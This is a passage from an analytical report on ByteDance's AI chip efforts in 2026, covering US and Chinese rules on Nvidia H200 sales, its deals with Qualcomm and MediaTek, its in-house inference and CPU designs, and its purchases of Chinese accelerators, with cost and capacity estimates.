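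The volume cap allows large sales to China only if Nvidia has already sold many H200s in the United States. To ship 200,000 to China, it needs to have shipped 400,000 to American customers. Those customers were moving to newer chips by 2026, so the cap was unlikely to rise much further.

The foundry condition may be harder to meet. TSMC makes the H200 on its 5/4-nanometer production lines, which were full in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia could most easily make the required promise for H200s that TSMC had already produced.

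BIS requires the buyer to control who trains or runs models on the H200s. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, rents computing power to other companies, so complying would have been much simpler if ByteDance used the chips only for its own models.

The testing condition also lets the US government collect its fee. An H200 made in Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing, and the import is subject to a 25 percent tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the fee became a tariff. At the $20,000 price reported for an H200 in December 2025, the tariff is $5,000 per chip, or $500 million for 100,000 chips. Nvidia warned in its May report that it might not be able to pass the full tariff on to customers.

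### China's response and the day of the SeedChip report

In mid-January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to let the H200 into the country. At the end of the month, it reported that China had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, though officials were still deciding the conditions.

When Reuters reported on SeedChip on February 11, ByteDance had conditional permission to buy H200s but had received none under the new policy. BIS had been accepting applications under that policy for less than four weeks. Nvidia says its first H200 licenses came in February and covered small amounts for specific customers. Later that month, Nvidia forecast $78 billion in revenue for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data center processors to China.

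This uncertainty is consistent with ByteDance's reported spending plan, which set aside money for both Nvidia chips and ByteDance's own. But it cannot explain why ByteDance began the SeedChip project. If samples were due in March, ByteDance's engineers must have done most of the design work in 2025, when the H20 was the best Nvidia chip the company could hope to import legally.

The conditional approvals did not lead to sales in the spring. In May, Nvidia reported that it had earned nothing from the H200 licenses. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that by early July China was considering letting Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others buy 200,000 H200s, less than half the number they had requested.

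Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said that officials were willing to admit some H200s to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" in China's AI industry. Companies still relied heavily on Nvidia for training, although Chinese chips were already taking over much of the inference work. The government still wanted the country to make its own chips, which would explain why officials would not admit as many H200s as companies wanted.

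### What ByteDance received

The first H200s arrived in the summer. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 in recent weeks, according to an August 18 Financial Times report summarized in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Chinese officials wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect demand for domestic chips, and told them they could ship the processors to Hong Kong. China was issuing import licenses case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

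Hong Kong met both governments' requirements because they classify it differently. It is outside the mainland's customs border, but US export rules treat it as part of China, so BIS would review license applications for shipments there case by case. If ByteDance applied to put the same H200s in its own data center in Singapore, BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial.

The difficulty with Hong Kong is electricity. The city cannot power most of the licensed chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. An H200 uses up to 700 watts, so ByteDance's remaining 90,000 would need

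90,000 × 700 watts = 63 megawatts

for the processors alone. If Tencent sent the same number, the total would be 126 megawatts, before counting the other parts of the servers, the networking and the cooling. A company would normally spread a load of that size over several large data centers or build a new one.

Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) confirms that sales were small. In the quarter that ended in late July, H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1 percent of the company's $89 billion in data center revenue, or less than $890 million. (Nvidia's 2027 fiscal year began in January 2026.) The 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received would have cost about $400 million at $20,000 each, which is consistent with Nvidia's figure, although some of them may have arrived after the quarter ended.

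These sales were also less profitable than Nvidia's others. Kress said the shipments lowered the company's gross margin, which was 75 percent. The tariff may be a large part of the reason. If Nvidia paid a $5,000 tariff on a chip it sold for $20,000, its margin could not exceed 75 percent even if the chip cost nothing to make.

Nvidia did not expect sales to grow. It raised its revenue forecast to $91 billion in May, $108 billion in August and $130 billion in November, each time assuming no data center processor sales to China. The November forecast is in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Nvidia sold some H200s after making the same assumption in May, so the November forecast does not mean that it planned to stop shipping. But ten months after the US rule took effect, Nvidia still would not promise investors any revenue from the Chinese companies it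 was allowed to supply.

### Nvidia chips in data centers outside China

ByteDance also uses Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. It can do this without importing them, and in some cases without owning them.

US license rules depend on where the buyer's parent company is based as well as where the chip is going, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains. An exporter therefore needs a license to send advanced chips even to ByteDance's subsidiaries outside China.

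Chinese companies could rent access to chips that were more advanced than the H200 and that they had no realistic chance of importing. For example, a cloud company in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips for its own data center and sell computing time on them to ByteDance, whose engineers could send a training job over the internet and get back the finished model.

BIS's rule of November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The rule gives the US government a say in whether cloud companies can rent computing power to ByteDance. Even a cloud company that expects to get a license may prefer a customer that does not require one.

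The table shows where ByteDance could use H200s after the new rule.

| Location | US position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | BIS reviews licenses case by case | Officials had admitted about 10,000 by August |
| Hong Kong | BIS reviews licenses case by case | Officials allow shipments |
| ByteDance's own data center in another country | BIS presumes that it will refuse a license | Officials prefer this to the mainland |
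| Another company's data center abroad | The owner needs a license if it supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies | ByteDance does not need to import anything |

How much ByteDance loses from the new rule depends on how much computing power it rents and which licenses BIS grants. ByteDance has not published its rented capacity or its total stock of Nvidia chips. The rule makes ByteDance's own chips more attractive only if they are slow enough to stay outside the US performance bands, because a faster SeedChip would face much the same restrictions abroad as an H200.

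### Whether SeedChip would replace Nvidia chips or add to them

SeedChip could replace some of the Nvidia chips ByteDance would otherwise buy. Alternatively, it could complement them, and ByteDance would use SeedChip to answer Doubao users' questions and Nvidia chips to train new models.

Which view is right depends on whether money or government restrictions limit ByteDance's purchases. If money is the limit, each SeedChip that does the work of an H200 means one fewer sale for Nvidia. If government restrictions are the limit, ByteDance will buy all the H200s it can get, with or without SeedChip, and its own chips will add to its computing power.

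Governments limited how many H200s ByteDance could buy in 2026. Chinese companies had asked for more than 400,000, and ByteDance had received about 10,000 by August. It could have afforded far more, since it was considering a capital budget of up to $70 billion and 100,000 H200s would have cost about $2 billion before the tariff. Having SeedChips that year would hardly have reduced its orders from Nvidia.

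A small number of H200s is also more useful for training than for inference. If each produced 2,440 tokens a second, as in the earlier example, 10,000 H200s could produce about 2.1 trillion tokens a day, roughly 1 percent of what Doubao's models were processing in June.

Training uses the H200's arithmetic more fully. A common estimate of the work involved is

training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

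The factor of 6 covers running each token through the model and working out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 20 billion active parameters, like Seed1.5-Thinking, and an assumed 15 trillion tokens of text, training takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. An H200 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and engineers might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, the 10,000 chips could finish the run in about five days. A model with ten times as many active parameters and twice as much text would take them more than three months.

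ByteDance would therefore have good reason to reserve its H200s for training and run Doubao on other chips. If Chinese officials keep most H200s out of the mainland, ByteDance has another reason to do this, because a chatbot responds faster from a data center near its users, and most of Doubao's are in mainland China. Training can take place wherever there is enough power, so ByteDance can still train models on H200s outside the mainland.

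SeedChip could complement Nvidia's chips by freeing them to train models, but many of ByteDance's are H20s, which are poorly suited to training because they have less than a sixth of an H200's computing power. If SeedChip took over the work of 100,000 H20s, ByteDance would gain only as much training power as about 15,000 H200s provide, and it would have to connect and power all 100,000 chips to use it. ByteDance would probably do better to keep the H20s on inference, which suits their fast memory, and use SeedChip for the growth in Doubao's traffic.

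The case for the substitute view is also stronger in the longer term. In its May report, Nvidia lists customers' own ASICs among its competitive risks and notes that they may suit workloads that do not need all of its systems' features. Inference for a single chatbot is an example. If ByteDance spent years adapting its software to its own chip, it might not switch back to Nvidia even if both governments lifted their restrictions.

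If SeedChip succeeds, it could reduce the number of H200s ByteDance is allowed to import. If officials approve Nvidia chips to relieve a shortage, a company with a good chip of its own has a weaker case for an exception. This would apply mainly to chips used for inference, because SeedChip would do little to relieve a shortage of training chips. James's article describes Chinese-made chips as already taking over the Chinese market, which would leave Nvidia little to win back.

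SeedChip would therefore have supplemented Nvidia's chips in 2026, because ByteDance could not get nearly as many of them as it wanted. SeedChip would become more of a substitute if Nvidia's chips became easier to get and SeedChip worked well.

### What SeedChip could cost Nvidia

The table estimates Nvidia's largest possible loss by assuming that every SeedChip replaced one H200 that ByteDance would otherwise have bought for $20,000. It compares the lost sales with Nvidia's reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and with the $50 billion a year that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in 2025 the company could earn from data center chips in China.

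| SeedChips | Lost sales | Share of one quarter's data center revenue | Share of a $50 billion Chinese market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $2 billion | 1.9 percent | 4 percent |
| 350,000 | $7 billion | 6.5 percent | 14 percent |

The loss would be smaller than the table shows, because a SeedChip that stayed within the US performance limits would be much slower than an H200 at prefill. ByteDance might need two SeedChips to replace one H200, which would halve the table's figures.

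The US clearance also limited how much Nvidia could lose in H200 sales to ByteDance. It covered up to 100,000 H200s, worth about $2 billion, and ByteDance had received about $200 million worth by August. That left at most about $1.8 billion in sales to lose under the clearance, even if ByteDance made 350,000 chips of its own. Much of that was already doubtful, since ByteDance had to find somewhere outside the mainland to put the H200s.

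Losing the whole $1.8 billion would have done Nvidia little harm in 2026, because it could not make enough chips to meet demand elsewhere and had already left China out of its forecasts. SeedChip would matter much more if Nvidia regained unrestricted access to the Chinese market. ByteDance would then be one of Nvidia's largest potential customers there, and would have SeedChip as an alternative when negotiating the price.

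## ByteDance's deals with chip designers, May to October 2026

ByteDance could go through a chip company that already had manufacturing capacity, rather than order directly from a foundry. On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm had agreed to supply ByteDance with chips for AI data centers. Over the next five months, other reports described a new kind of inference chip, a server CPU and talks with the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek.

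### The Qualcomm agreement

Bloomberg reported that ByteDance would buy millions of Qualcomm ASICs to support its AI agent software, according to Singh's summary for Reuters. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching the web, running code and checking the results. A separate source told Bloomberg that Qualcomm would also help ByteDance start production of a chip it had already designed, according to Quartz.

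Supplying chips is a different business from helping with a customer's design, and either could go ahead without the other. But the two sources may have been describing the same chip, if ByteDance had designed the ASICs and Qualcomm was having them made. It is also unclear whether the finished design was SeedChip.

Qualcomm declined to comment, ByteDance did not reply, and Reuters could not verify the report. A month later, Reuters' *Qualcomm in talks to provide custom chip-design services to ByteDance, sources say* cited four sources who described only talks. Three of them said that the outcome was uncertain and that ByteDance could still choose other partners. Perhaps the companies had agreed on a supply of chips but were still negotiating over design work. In October, Bloomberg again reported that ByteDance had arranged to buy millions of AI chips from Qualcomm, according to 杨 (2026),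 in *消息称字节跳动洽谈采购联发科 AI 芯片用于数据中心*.

"Millions" is a surprisingly large number for AI accelerators. If two million chips each had as much HBM as an H200, they would need 282 million gigabytes, about 40 percent of the HBM4 that Samsung planned to make in 2026. At $5,000 each, they would cost $10 billion, a third of ByteDance's planned capital spending for the year as of May. ByteDance must therefore have been planning to take delivery over several years or to buy much smaller and cheaper chips. One of Reuters' sources said the talks concerned video processing units, with mass production to start by the end of 2026. ByteDance could use a lot of those for TikTok and Douyin, but they would be an odd choice for agent software.

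Bloomberg's report also said that manufacturers such as TSMC would not break US rules as long as the chips stayed within the permitted computing power. The Next Web's *The Qualcomm-ByteDance ASIC deal works around US export controls by design* stated as fact that Qualcomm's chips were within the limits and that ByteDance was engineering its own design to stay within them. Neither company has published a speed for either chip, so outsiders cannot check these claims.

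The US limits apply to each chip, not to the whole order. Two million chips with the H20's TPP of 2,368 would match the arithmetic capacity of 300,000 H200s, three times the number the United States had cleared ByteDance to buy. Even if the order were legal, it could lead BIS to require a license for that chip.

### What a design partner contributes

An engineer designing a chip first writes code, called RTL, that specifies what the circuits do on each tick of the clock. Turning this code into a working product takes a lot of specialized work, and a partner can do much of it. Tony Pialis, who runs Qualcomm's data center business, said at an investor event that Qualcomm's help can start with the RTL or with a design the customer has finished (Qualcomm, 2026, transcript).

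The partner can supply ready-made circuit blocks. Two of Reuters' sources said that ByteDance's chips would partly use technology from Alphawave, a connectivity company that Pialis founded and Qualcomm bought in 2025. Alphawave designs circuits that gather data from many slow wires inside a chip and send it over one fast connection to another chip. If each connection carries 224 gigabits (28 gigabytes) a second, a chip needs 16 of them to send 448 gigabytes a second to its neighbors. These circuits are hard to design because electrical noise easily corrupts signals at that speed, and because engineers have to adapt the circuits to each manufacturing process.

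The next step is physical design, in which engineers use software to decide where to put billions of transistors and how to wire them together. They then check that every signal arrives in time and that no part of the chip overheats.

A partner can also divide a large design into chiplets, smaller dies that a packaging plant joins together. This wastes less silicon because the manufacturer can test the chiplets separately and throw away only the bad ones. If 60 percent of large dies work, and each half is equally likely to have a fault, about 77 percent of half-size dies will work (0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.6). However, joining the chiplets adds cost and some delay to the signals between them.

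The partner's place in the foundry's schedule may have mattered more to ByteDance than any of this engineering. Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, told investors that the company uses over a million advanced wafers a year and tapes out more than 75 chips. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 SeedChips would take about 2,600 wafers, or 0.26 percent of Qualcomm's annual total. A foundry has little reason to make room for such a small order from a new Chinese customer, but Qualcomm could fit it into the capacity it already has. Amon also said that Qualcomm had wafers and memory committed for all the data center revenue it forecast for its 2027 fiscal year. ByteDance had reportedly been seeking both wafers and memory from Samsung.

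Qualcomm also has a legal advantage, because BIS will accept its word on a chip's performance but not ByteDance's.

The disadvantages are that ByteDance has to pay Qualcomm a profit margin and compete with Qualcomm's other customers for supply. It would also depend on an American company for chips that it wanted partly because American supplies had become unreliable.

### What Qualcomm told investors

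Qualcomm (2026) said in April that its custom chip for a "leading hyperscaler", a company with very large data centers, was on track to start shipping later in the year. At the investor event on June 24, the same day as Reuters' report on the talks, Pialis said Qualcomm had won two such customers in the past six months. The chief financial officer, Akash Palkhiwala, expected each to bring in more than $1 billion in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in the autumn of 2026. Neither executive named the customers.

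ByteDance could be one of them. It runs enormous data centers, and the start of shipments matches the date that Reuters' source gave for the video processors. But there are other candidates, including Amazon. Qualcomm (2026) announced a data center collaboration with Amazon in September. If ByteDance is one of the two, $1 billion for two million chips would be only $500 each, so either most of the chips would have to come in later years or they would have to be far cheaper than an ordinary AI accelerator.

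*The chips are down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Amon said in November that Qualcomm would pass $5 billion in data center revenue by the end of fiscal 2027. He told analysts that supply, not demand, was limiting the business. Qualcomm's capacity still gave ByteDance an advantage over placing a small order alone, but it was limited, so ByteDance could not count on getting extra chips quickly.

### A chip modeled on Groq's

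On May 29, three days after the Bloomberg report, The Information reported, citing three people, that ByteDance was developing an inference chip with a structure similar to Groq's language processing units (LPUs). ByteDance was also working with Innostar, a Chinese start-up, on how to build Innostar's memory technology into the chip. This chip was still in development, so it was probably not the finished design that Qualcomm was going to help produce. It is also unlikely to be SeedChip if SeedChip needed HBM from Samsung, since Groq's approach is meant to avoid HBM.

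An LPU keeps the model's weights in static random-access memory, or SRAM, on the processor itself. Groq gives a speed of up to 80 terabytes a second for the memory on its first chip, compared with 4.8 for the H200's HBM. In the earlier example, a model reads 20 gigabytes of weights to produce each token. If a group of LPUs holds the model and works through it one chip after another, reading the weights takes

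20 GB ÷ 80,000 GB per second = 0.25 milliseconds

That gives a ceiling of 4,000 tokens a second for one user, compared with 240 on an H200. The real speed is much lower because the chips also have to do the arithmetic and pass their results along.

Agents benefit from this speed because they often have to finish one step before starting the next. According to Pialis, a single request to an agent can set off 50 to 100 inference requests. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests in a row and each produces 500 tokens. The user would wait 104 seconds for all 25,000 tokens at 240 tokens a second, but only 25 seconds at 1,000 tokens a second.

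The disadvantage is that SRAM takes up a lot of space. It normally uses six transistors to store each bit, so Groq's first chip has room for only 230 megabytes. The minimum number of chips for a model is

chips = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory per chip

The table assumes one byte per parameter. It also includes a hypothetical chip with 500 megabytes of memory, since a newer manufacturing process could fit more on a chip.

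| Model | Chips with 230 MB | Chips with 500 MB | H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 305 | 140 | 1 |
| 200 billion (the size of Seed1.5-Thinking) | 870 | 400 | 2 |
| 5 trillion (ByteDance's reported plan) | 21,740 | 10,000 | 36 |

These figures don't include memory for users' KV caches. For Llama 3 70B, the caches for 32 conversations of 4,000 tokens each, or for a single one of 128,000, take up about 43 gigabytes, which would require another 187 of the smaller chips. That would bring the total to 492, not far from the 576 chips Groq has used for a model of that size.

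Using hundreds of chips makes economic sense only if most of them are busy. While one chip works on the first user's token, the chips before it can work on other users' tokens, as on an assembly line. Keeping the chips busy is harder with a mixture-of-experts model such as Seed1.5-Thinking, which uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token. The chips holding the other experts sit idle unless other users' tokens need them. ByteDance has enough traffic to keep such a system busy, but it would have to buy hundreds of chips before it could serve one user.

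Groq's compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the hardware, schedules the work of its LPU chips in advance. A GPU makes many of these decisions while it is running, such as what to work on while it waits for data from memory. Every operation and transfer on an LPU takes a known amount of time. If one chip will finish a calculation on tick 1,000 and the result takes 200 ticks to reach the next chip, the compiler schedules that chip to use it on tick 1,200. The chips do not need to send requests or check whether the data has arrived, and the designers can leave out much of the circuitry that manages a GPU's work.

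A fixed schedule makes the hardware simpler but the compiler much harder to write. Engineers have to compile each new model for a particular arrangement of chips. The compiler also cannot determine in advance which experts a token will need, so it has to reserve time for several possibilities. ByteDance would need to write such a compiler or find a partner with one, because copying the general structure of Groq's hardware would not provide it.

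Groq's approach could help ByteDance stay within US export limits. A chip that reads 80 terabytes a second, at two operations per byte, needs 160 trillion operations a second to keep up. At 8 bits, that is a TPP of 1,280, which is below all the US performance bands, although prefill would be slow on each chip. The 230 megabytes of SRAM need about 11 billion transistors, which leaves 19 billion for everything else before the chip reaches BIS's 30 billion limit. GlobalFoundries made Groq's first chip on a 14-nanometer process, which some Chinese foundries can also offer, so ByteDance might not need a foreign foundry.

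### Innostar's memory

Innostar specializes in resistive memory, or ReRAM. Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance is reportedly developing its own custom AI CPUs* says that ByteDance and Alibaba have both invested in the company, and suggests that Innostar's technology could let ByteDance do without expensive HBM.

Each ReRAM cell has a thin insulating film between two electrodes. One voltage pulse forms a tiny conducting path through the film, and another breaks it. To read the cell, the chip applies a smaller voltage and measures the current, which is strong for one value and weak for the other. The cell keeps its value without power.

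A typical ReRAM cell needs one transistor, compared with six for SRAM, and manufacturers can put the film among the layers of wiring above the transistors. If ByteDance could fit four times as much ReRAM as SRAM into the same area, each chip would hold 920 megabytes, and a 200-billion-parameter model would need 218 chips instead of 870. ByteDance could keep the weights close to the arithmetic units and would not have to buy HBM to store them. Getting the ReRAM from a Chinese supplier would also avoid the US license requirement for HBM sold separately to China.

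ReRAM suits inference in one respect, because inference reads the weights constantly but does not change them. Writing to ReRAM is slow and gradually wears out the cells, so it is poorly suited to the KV cache, which grows with every token. The chip would still need SRAM or another memory for the cache. ReRAM is also slower to read than SRAM, and companies have mostly used it in small amounts, in products such as microcontrollers. Storing hundreds of megabytes on an AI processor would be a large increase.

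It is therefore plausible that ReRAM would hold the weights, but this is an inference from what Innostar makes. The Information's sources said the companies were still working out how to integrate the memory, and it may be a long time before ByteDance can use it in place of HBM.

Qualcomm has a different approach to the same problem. Its planned AI250 accelerator, due in mid-2027, has the processor directly under a stack of ordinary memory chips (DRAM), so data travels only a short vertical distance. Pialis said this gives six times the bandwidth per watt of competing HBM designs and 200 times the capacity per watt of SRAM. These are a vendor's figures for an unreleased product, and nobody has reported that ByteDance plans to use the technology. But Qualcomm offers it to custom chip customers, so ByteDance might have an alternative if Innostar's memory proves unsuitable.

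### The server CPU

ByteDance's plans for a CPU are further along. Three people told Chen in June that the company aimed to finish designing its next CPU by early 2027 at the latest and begin mass production in the second half of that year. The new CPU would succeed the version ByteDance had used since late 2025. Another source said the company might tape it out sooner because it needed CPUs urgently.

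Agents are one reason for the urgency. When a model runs a program, searches a database or opens a web page, a CPU usually does that work while the accelerator sits idle or handles other requests. More agents therefore require more CPUs for each accelerator. Intel and AMD, which supply most of ByteDance's CPUs, had recently raised prices by 10 to 35 percent from one quarter to the next, according to TrendForce's *ByteDance Reportedly Eyes Next-Gen In-House CPU for 2H27 Mass Production* (2026), which cites Reuters.

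Chen reported that Qualcomm was helping to speed up development and secure foundry capacity. If ByteDance sent the design to a foundry in February 2027, it would normally get samples in August, leaving only four months to test them and start volume production before the end of the year. Amon said Qualcomm sometimes starts large-scale production as soon as TSMC has finished a chip's masks, without waiting for samples. That requires a lot of confidence in the design, and Qualcomm has more experience to base it on than ByteDance does. Qualcomm's own server CPU, the C1000, is not due until mid-2028, so the chip it is helping ByteDance produce would arrive first.

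Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, describes the project as being at an earlier stage, with ByteDance still working on the concept and design and considering both Arm and RISC-V. These are instruction sets, the lists of basic commands a processor can carry out. A company has to choose one very early because all the software depends on it. If ByteDance had not chosen by mid-2026, it would have struggled to finish the design by early 2027. Reuters' sources may have been talking about a later CPU, or the schedule that Chen reported may have been optimistic.

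The same article confuses the CPU with the inference chip. It says the CPU is inspired by Groq's LPUs and may use Innostar's memory, but The Information had reported both details about a chip for running AI models. A CPU has to handle ordinary programs, which constantly choose what to do next based on the data they receive, while an LPU follows a schedule that the compiler has already fixed. Reuters' June article on Qualcomm also lists the AI inference chip and the CPUs as separate projects. Tom's Hardware adds that ByteDance does not seem to have its own chip design teams, which seems inconsistent with reports of a chip unit of about 1,000 people.

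Udinmwen (2026), in *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely*, probably made a similar mistake in July. One version of the headline described an AI accelerator that would rival Nvidia "within months", but the article's summary mentions Qualcomm's help in securing foundry capacity, a detail Chen had reported about the CPU a week earlier. A new CPU would reduce ByteDance's purchases from Intel and AMD but would not replace Nvidia's accelerators.

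### Talks with MediaTek

Bloomberg reported on October 15 that ByteDance was also in advanced talks to buy custom chips for its data centers from MediaTek, which is best known for smartphone chips. The deal could make ByteDance the second-largest customer of MediaTek's ASIC business, after Google, according to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026).

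MediaTek had good reason to want the order. It expected about $2 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026 and was aiming for 15 percent of an $80 billion data center chip market in 2027, 杨 reports. That would be $12 billion, six times the 2026 figure. In September, Nvidia had announced a $3.5 billion investment in MediaTek, so Nvidia stood to benefit a little from a deal that might reduce ByteDance's need for Nvidia's chips.

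MediaTek would give ByteDance a second source of chips at a time when Qualcomm could not get enough supply for its customers. Having two suppliers would also help ByteDance negotiate prices and protect it if one of them had a problem with a design. It would do less to protect against a shortage at TSMC, which makes advanced chips for both MediaTek and Qualcomm. ByteDance would still face the US performance limits, which apply to both suppliers' chips.

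ByteDance and MediaTek had not completed their chip supply deal when Bloomberg reported on it, and the number of chips was still undecided. Reuters could not immediately verify the talks (Manoj, 2026, *ByteDance nears chip supply deal with MediaTek for data centres*).

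## Chinese-made AI chips at ByteDance and its rivals

While ByteDance negotiated with Qualcomm and MediaTek, it was also buying finished accelerators from Chinese companies. The reported orders total far more than the 100,000 SeedChips it planned for 2026, and most of the ordered chips, like the SeedChip, are for inference. Chinese companies took nearly 41 percent of China's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, and the government was pressing internet companies to buy more from them.

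*ByteDance Is in Talks to Buy Iluvatar AI Chips, Sources Say* (Lv and Chen, 2026) describes Huawei's Ascend chips as the basis for ByteDance's pre-training, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Chips from Cambricon, a Beijing company, do some of the medium and high-end inference. Chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai company, are for large volumes of ordinary online requests.

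### Huawei and Cambricon

At the end of 2025, TechNode (2025) relayed a Chinese report that ByteDance planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) of Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. This was about a quarter of the 160 billion yuan that ByteDance then planned to spend on AI. The report attributed the planned purchases to the loss of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and rapid growth in token use.

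Capital Brief's *ByteDance taps Huawei chips for AI models amid US curbs*, which summarizes an earlier Reuters report, describes ByteDance as one of the largest buyers of Huawei's chips and reports that it was already using the Ascend 910B for less demanding inference. This is hard to reconcile with "almost none," but both accounts could be right if ByteDance bought its 910Bs before 2025 and then stopped.

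Large private internet companies had been reluctant to buy many of the 910B's successor, the 910C, but they liked the next chip, the 950PR, better. It is only slightly faster than the 910C at raw arithmetic, but Huawei designed it for inference and made it more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA software, so customers can move their models to it with less work. After successful tests, ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it, according to Reuters' *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026). The basic version uses ordinary DDR memory and costs about 50,000 yuan ($6,900), while a version with HBM costs about 70,000 yuan. Memory speed limits generating answers (decode) much more than processing prompts (prefill), so the basic version is probably better at prefill.

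Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 of these chips in 2026. At the reported prices, 40 billion yuan would buy between 570,000 and 800,000 of them, or at least three-quarters of Huawei's planned output. ByteDance is unlikely to have secured that many. In the spring, The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered hundreds of thousands, and that the rush had pushed the price up by 20 percent. So either the 40 billion yuan also covered other products, such as older Ascend chips or complete servers, or ByteDance spent less than planned.

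Cambricon got about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2025 from one customer, which Chinese media identify as ByteDance, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese business magazine Caixin reported that ByteDance had pre-ordered about 200,000 of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 chips. Cambricon delivered an estimated 116,000 accelerators of all kinds in 2025, so it cannot have filled that order in one year.

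The same figures give a rough price. Cambricon's revenue in 2025 was 6.5 billion yuan, nearly all of it presumably from these chips:

6.5 billion yuan ÷ 116,000 chips ≈ 56,000 yuan per chip

At that price, 200,000 chips would cost about 11 billion yuan. Cambricon's goal for 2026 was 500,000 accelerators, including up to 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Cambricon was probably well behind by the summer. TrendForce puts its revenue from data center products in the first half at 6 billion yuan, which equals about 107,000 chips at the 2025 price. The total would be higher if Cambricon was selling more of its cheaper models.

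### Iluvatar CoreX and Kunlunxin

In June 2026, two people told Reuters that ByteDance was in talks with Iluvatar, which expected to ship it at least 50,000 chips that year, mostly for inference. Iluvatar makes the Zhikai series for inference and the Tiangai series for training, and Lv and Chen's sources said the talks covered both. Until then, Iluvatar had sold mainly to government projects.

On June 18, Liu (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post that ByteDance had already bought tens of thousands of Iluvatar's processors at a favorable price. It may have bought a first batch and been negotiating for more. Either way, ByteDance would be buying a large share of Iluvatar's output, since the brokerage Huatai Securities expected Iluvatar to ship just over 100,000 chips that year.

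Huatai estimates an average price of 12,000 yuan ($1,775) for a Zhikai chip, less than a quarter of the price of a basic 950PR. An order of 50,000 would cost about 600 million yuan, or $89 million. A chip that cheap is unlikely to have much HBM, and ByteDance would probably use it for smaller models.

Reuters' sources also said ByteDance was considering chips from Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip unit, but gave no quantity or price. Baidu has its own chatbot and cloud business, so ByteDance would be buying from a direct competitor.

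| Chip | Main work | Number reported for ByteDance | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Inference | Part of three companies' orders for hundreds of thousands | 50,000 yuan, or 70,000 with HBM |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | Medium and high-end inference | About 200,000 | Roughly 56,000 yuan (estimate from revenue) |
| Iluvatar, mostly Zhikai | High-volume online inference | At least 50,000 | About 12,000 yuan for Zhikai |
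| SeedChip | Inference | At least 100,000 planned for 2026 | Not reported |

The Cambricon and Iluvatar chips alone total two and a half times the SeedChip target, although ByteDance may receive the Cambricon chips over several years. Even if ByteDance had made every SeedChip on schedule, SeedChip would have been one of several inference chips in its data centers, and the company had other suppliers if the project failed.

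### What ByteDance trained on Chinese chips

Inference is an easier job for a new chip than training, but ByteDance disclosed on December 5, 2026, that it had used Chinese chips for training too. Zhu Wenjia, who works on post-training in ByteDance's Seed division, said in a speech that Seed had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models, which it released openly in 2025, on Chinese accelerators. Zhu said the experience would help Seed train larger models on the next generation of Chinese chips, which "may" provide crucial support for large-scale training, according to the text printed in Cailianshe's *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (2026).

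The statement shows that ByteDance could complete a pre-training run on these chips and produce models good enough to publish. Outsiders can download and test the models but cannot tell from them how long the run took, what it cost or how many chips it needed. Zhu did not give these details or name the chips' maker. Huawei is the most likely candidate, given the role that Lv and Chen describe for its chips. The earlier Reuters report also said ByteDance planned to train a model on the Ascend 910B, and one source expected that model to be weaker than Doubao's existing one. Seed-OSS may have come out of that plan.

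A much larger model is a different problem. ByteDance reportedly plans one with 5 trillion parameters. Suppose that it uses a tenth of them for each token, as Seed1.5-Thinking does, and that ByteDance trains it on 200 trillion tokens, which is Zhu's figure for what the leading foreign laboratories may now use. By the earlier formula, this takes

6 × 500 billion × 200 trillion = 6 × 10²⁶ operations

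That is more than 300 times as much computation as the earlier example, a model with 20 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. ByteDance would need many more chips to finish in a reasonable time, and those chips would have to exchange results constantly.

Breakdowns also become more frequent as a cluster grows:

time between failures in the cluster = time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

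If each chip fails once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, a cluster of 1,000 has a failure every 50 hours and a cluster of 20,000 has one every two and a half hours. Each failure can halt a training run until engineers replace the chip and restart from the last saved copy of the model, so a system that works well with 1,000 chips may make little progress with 20,000. AI钦天监 (2026) notes in *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* that getting 10,000 Chinese chips to work together reliably takes time even after they enter mass production.

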